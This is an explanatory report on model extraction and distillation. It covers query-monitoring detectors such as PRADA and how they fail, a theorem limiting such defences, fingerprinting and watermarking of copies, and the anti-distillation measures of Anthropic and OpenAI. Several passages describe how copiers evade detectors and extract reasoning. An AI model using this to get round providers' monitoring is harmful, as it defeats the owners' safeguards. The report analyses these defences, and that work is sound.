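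The PRADA paper tests its detector on four copying methods and on simulated honest users. The table shows how many queries each method had sent when PRADA raised an alarm, with two sensitivity settings for traffic signs.

| Copying method | Digits | Traffic signs, less sensitive | Traffic signs, more sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues' | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Papernot and colleagues' | 120 | 430 | 430 |
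| Juuti and colleagues' first | 140 | Missed | 440 |
| Juuti and colleagues' second | Not tested | 550 | 440 |
| False alarms | 0% | 0% | 0.1%, leaving out one kind of honest user |

The last figure leaves out one honest user, a self-driving car that sends a series of pictures of the same sign as it approaches. On the more sensitive setting, these pictures caused many false alarms because each one closely resembled the one before. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that PRADA may not be reliable in every application.

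PRADA raised a false alarm in 0.1% of 50-query blocks, which can still mean a sizeable risk for a customer who sends many queries. A customer who sends 6,000 queries has 120 such blocks. If false alarms occur independently, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11%.

Detectors of this kind have worked poorly against attackers who adapt or use other methods. Juuti and colleagues estimated that a copier who knew exactly how PRADA worked could avoid it, but would need at least 300% to 1,000% more queries. *D-ADD* reports that PRADA misses several later kinds of copying altogether. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a review of more than 100 papers on attacks and defences, concludes that attackers can fool many defences and that others work only under specific conditions.

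Other detectors are meant to catch people designing adversarial examples, which often involves submitting many slightly altered versions of one image. They store recent queries and flag new ones that are too similar to them. A looser definition of "similar" catches more attackers but also flags more honest users. Hooda and colleagues, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms.

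Monitoring can still reduce what a copier gains. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested this with a small language model that initially solved 3.5% of school mathematics problems in a test set. Training on answers to 10,000 questions raised its score by 15.9 percentage points. The most successful campaign that escaped every detector raised it by only 4.4 points. The size of the reduction is uncertain because that smaller gain is about 18 of 400 problems, for one small model on one test.

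### A theoretical limit on watching queries

Ari Karchmer has studied whether an owner could ever prove that a defence of this kind works. The theory covers defences that examine only the queries and run efficiently (in polynomial time). A good defence must let honest users use the model freely and prevent copiers from reconstructing it. If a defence does both, and the model is hard to learn from ordinary examples, the owner has a proof of security.

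Karchmer proved that no efficient defence can meet both conditions for every model that a decision tree of moderate (polynomial) size can compute. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is very hard, which is unproven but widely assumed in cryptography. The problem is to work out a secret string of zeros and ones from many clues, some of them wrong, about whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. If this is as hard as cryptographers believe, a copier can learn such a model with queries that no efficient program can distinguish from honest ones.

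The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but some detectors may still work against some copiers, because real copiers may use much cruder methods than the proof allows. The theorem also doesn't apply to providers that use other evidence, such as payment details or the network addresses that helped Anthropic attribute the distillation campaigns.

### Recognising a copy afterwards

An owner who cannot prevent copying may still be able to show that it happened. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes two approaches. The owner can train the model to give unusual answers to secret inputs, known as a watermark, and check whether the suspected copy gives them too, though a copier may be able to remove the watermark. The owner can also use the original training data to test whether the suspected copy derives from it.

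Xiaoyu Cao, Jinyuan Jia and Neil Gong developed a third approach, IPGuard, which uses the decision boundary as a fingerprint. The owner finds inputs close to the finished model's boundary and records the labels the model gives them. A suspected copy that gives most of them the same labels probably came from the original. Ordinary photographs would be much less useful, because accurate classifiers agree on most of them. IPGuard leaves the original's accuracy unchanged, since the owner does not have to retrain it.

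Suppose a fingerprint consists of 100 images near the boundary between cats and dogs. If an unrelated classifier matched each label with a probability of one half, independently of the others, it would match 80 or more less than once in a billion tries. Real classifiers learn many of the same features, so their matches are not independent, and the owner has to measure how often unrelated models match before choosing a threshold.

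In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, IPGuard recognised copies that started with the original's weights, even after the researchers had modified them, for example by further training. It did not misidentify unrelated classifiers as copies. A surrogate trained only on the original's answers is harder to recognise because its decision boundary may differ. Jagielski and colleagues' copies agreed with the original much less often on adversarial examples than on ordinary images. A copy that reproduces the boundary more accurately, as Biton Dor and Mirsky's did, should be easier to recognise.

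Owners of language models can put a statistical watermark in the text their models generate. A method John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023 secretly divides the vocabulary before each word and makes the model slightly favour one part. If half of the words in ordinary text come from the favoured part, a 1,000-word text will contain about 500 of them. Finding 600 would be more than six standard deviations above that, far too many to put down to chance. A model trained on such text may acquire the same preference. However, *Antidistillation is Cheap* points out that watermarks and fingerprints only provide evidence after a model has been distilled and do not prevent distillation. The owner must also be able to query the suspected copy, which is impossible if a company uses it only internally.

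### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the number as "10 to 100 times lower" than before. This figure does not show whether distillers collected fewer ordinary answers, or how much less capable their models became. It would also leave out any campaign that Anthropic did not detect.

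Xu Chao describes Anthropic's defences against distillation in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. Anthropic limited which accounts and models can reuse Claude's reasoning, and added classifiers that block attempts to extract it, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. It tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying, charges for most blocked requests, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Some honest developers had to change their software, and a few will pay for requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away paying customers who were distilling Claude.

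Anthropic's own tests show why it concentrated on reasoning. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries still scored 71.8%.

In September, OpenAI said it was strengthening its defences after the summer's campaign, although the operators had not broken its encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations. On 20 November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out defences based on model training, safeguards on individual requests, detection of coordinated campaigns, and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The improvement is large for the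 attacks OpenAI tried, but Libon and colleagues' results suggest it may not hold against attackers who adapt.

### Auditors need what copiers want

The clinical audit by GPT-6 Astra relied on much the same access that someone copying the model would want, and it produced a surrogate that could stand in for the model. Returning only labels would have hindered the audit, and a detector that looks for series of similar queries might have flagged it. The owner may not be able to tell from queries alone whether someone is auditing a model or copying it.

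Providers want to control who gets detailed access. Anthropic argues that distillation lets other companies release highly capable models without equally strong safeguards, and it wants other developers to adopt similar defences so that distillers cannot switch to a less protected model. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* recommends stricter checks on educational accounts and security research programmes, because distillers can exploit them. Independent researchers are likely to use these accounts too.

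Users and auditors want more openness. O'Shei argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the tokens are often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Libon and colleagues ask developers of defences to specify what kind of attacker they tested against. Without that information, an outside auditor cannot judge whether a defence would withstand a more capable attacker, and regulators may rely on a defence that does not work.

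In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for research on AI safety, in which companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Some companies already run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider these inadequate, partly because the company chooses who takes part. A safe harbour would need checks on identity and purpose to exclude people posing as researchers to copy a model. It would also not give researchers the scores or reasoning that the provider withholds from everyone.
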